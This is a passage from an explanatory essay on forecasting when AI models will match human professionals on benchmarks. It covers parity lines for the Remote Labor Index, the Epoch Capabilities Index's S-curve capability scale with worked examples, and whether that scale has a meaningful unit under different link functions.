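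Parity with a professional is the score that a second professional of equal skill would get. Evaluators would prefer the second professional's work in about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. If a share t of all comparisons are ties, the second professional's work is at least as good in 50% + t/2 of them. The parity line is therefore 50% with no ties and 60% with 20% ties. The four curves reach 60% between late December 2026 and August 2027.

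Under the other reading, the right comparison is the share of commissions that a competent freelancer completes to the client's satisfaction. That share is presumably much higher, perhaps 90% or more, so the choice of curve matters a great deal. The index's makers could settle the question by paying new professionals to redo a sample of the projects and having the evaluators grade that work blind. Until they do, a forecast should give a date for each line.

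A buyer may care about a third, much lower line. The projects are worth about $600 each on average, so an AI attempt costing $150 breaks even if it succeeds one time in four and the buyer can recognise the failures cheaply. But checking a 3D model or an architectural drawing properly takes skill, and could easily cost more than the AI saves.

Even the highest line falls short of replacing a profession. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of digital professions. The index's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas a freelancer also has to find the client, work out what the client wants and deal with changes of mind.

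### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Models cover a single benchmark's range so quickly that some forecasters use an unbounded measure instead, such as time horizons. Time horizons do not work on the Remote Labor Index, because the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, takes another route. It gives every model one number for its capability, and every benchmark one number for its difficulty and one for its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-curve links them:

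score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50% after the correction for guessing. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, which covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks by November 2025.

An invented example shows how this method compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Benchmark A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and benchmark B has difficulty 2 and slope 2. Model X scores 73% on A, so its capability is 1.0. Model Y scores 27% on B, so its capability is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Model Y is therefore stronger, despite its lower score. The formula predicts that Y would score 82% on A and X would score 12% on B. The comparison relies on other models that were tested on both benchmarks to put the two on the same scale.

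Human scores can be converted to the same capability scale. If people score 90% on both benchmarks, human parity corresponds to a capability of 2.2 on A and 3.1 on B. With the best model at 1.5 and capability rising by 0.6 a year, parity comes in 1.2 years on A and 2.7 on B. The unbounded scale still gives a separate parity date for each benchmark and still depends on an S-curve, which now links capability to score instead of time to score. But it estimates the pace of progress from dozens of benchmarks instead of a few record scores on one.

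The method's own trend is about 0.6 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By the method's estimate, developers also need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. In simulated data, the method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, although the simulations assumed a single, sudden change.

The researchers' other link, the cut-off straight line, would give much the same parity date as the S-curve if the human level is 50%. If it is 98%, the two dates could be far apart, because reaching that score takes only a small further gain in capability on the cut-off line but a large one on the S-curve.

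Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend and beat the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. A week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

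At 14 points a year, the record would reach 200 in about autumn 2028. To tell whether 200 means human parity, a forecaster has to convert it into a score on a test that people have taken, using that test's difficulty and slope, but a benchmark hard enough to be informative in 2028 may not exist yet.

### Does the scale have a unit?

A straight line on the index may not mean steady progress, because the index has no natural unit and its straightness partly comes from the choice of link. A thermometer has the same problem if nobody knows how evenly its liquid expands. The index can reliably rank models, but equal gaps on it represent equal differences in capability only if moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to 73%.

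Other S-shaped curves make different assumptions. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark over four successive years are 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The table gives the yearly gain in capability under a logistic link, a Gompertz link, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than the logistic, and a mirror-image Gompertz link, which approaches it faster. The last column gives the time needed to rise from 88% to human parity at 98% if capability keeps growing at its average yearly gain.

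| Link | 27% to 50% | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | Progress seems to | Years to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Stay steady | 1.9 |
| Gompertz | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Speed up | 2.4 |
| Mirror-image Gompertz | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Slow down | 1.0 |

All three links reproduce the four scores exactly, but only the logistic makes the trend straight. Results on several benchmarks can help to choose between links, because each model must then have the same capability on all of them. This method assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. That is only approximately true of real benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of them.

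Benchmarks differ in slope, so one more unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks. If the slopes were equal, the factor would be the same on every task, and the index would have a real unit, as Elo ratings do. Even then, the unit would measure success on benchmark questions, and doubling those odds need not double anything a user cares about.

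Benchmark makers also design tests to separate the current best systems, and they responded to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 with many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the faster rise in the index since 2024 may therefore come from the tests, which increasingly measured what the new models were best at.

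Defenders of the index can fairly argue that changing the link would mostly shift the distances between neighbouring models and leave the overall pattern intact. Replacing the scores with ranks gives a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. This similarity offers limited reassurance, however, because a trend in ranks depends on how often companies release models. A company that split one large improvement into ten small releases would climb ten places instead of one.

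Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in other measures and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first two are not fully independent checks, because both also combine older, easier tests with newer ones that separate models more sharply. Part of the acceleration could therefore be a shared artefact. Programmers' reported productivity and AI companies' revenue growth would be better evidence, although neither measures capability directly.

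A scale without a natural unit can still predict well, which is what matters most for a parity date. A straight-line trend on the logistic scale is a forecast that new scores can contradict. Two such forecasts, the one from September 2024 described earlier and the 2026 trend when Fable 5.2 arrived, were both slightly low. A forecaster can also check how far the parity date moves when refitted with a Gompertz link. On the invented benchmark above, it moves by half a year for a parity line at 98%, while a line at 80% has already been crossed under every link.
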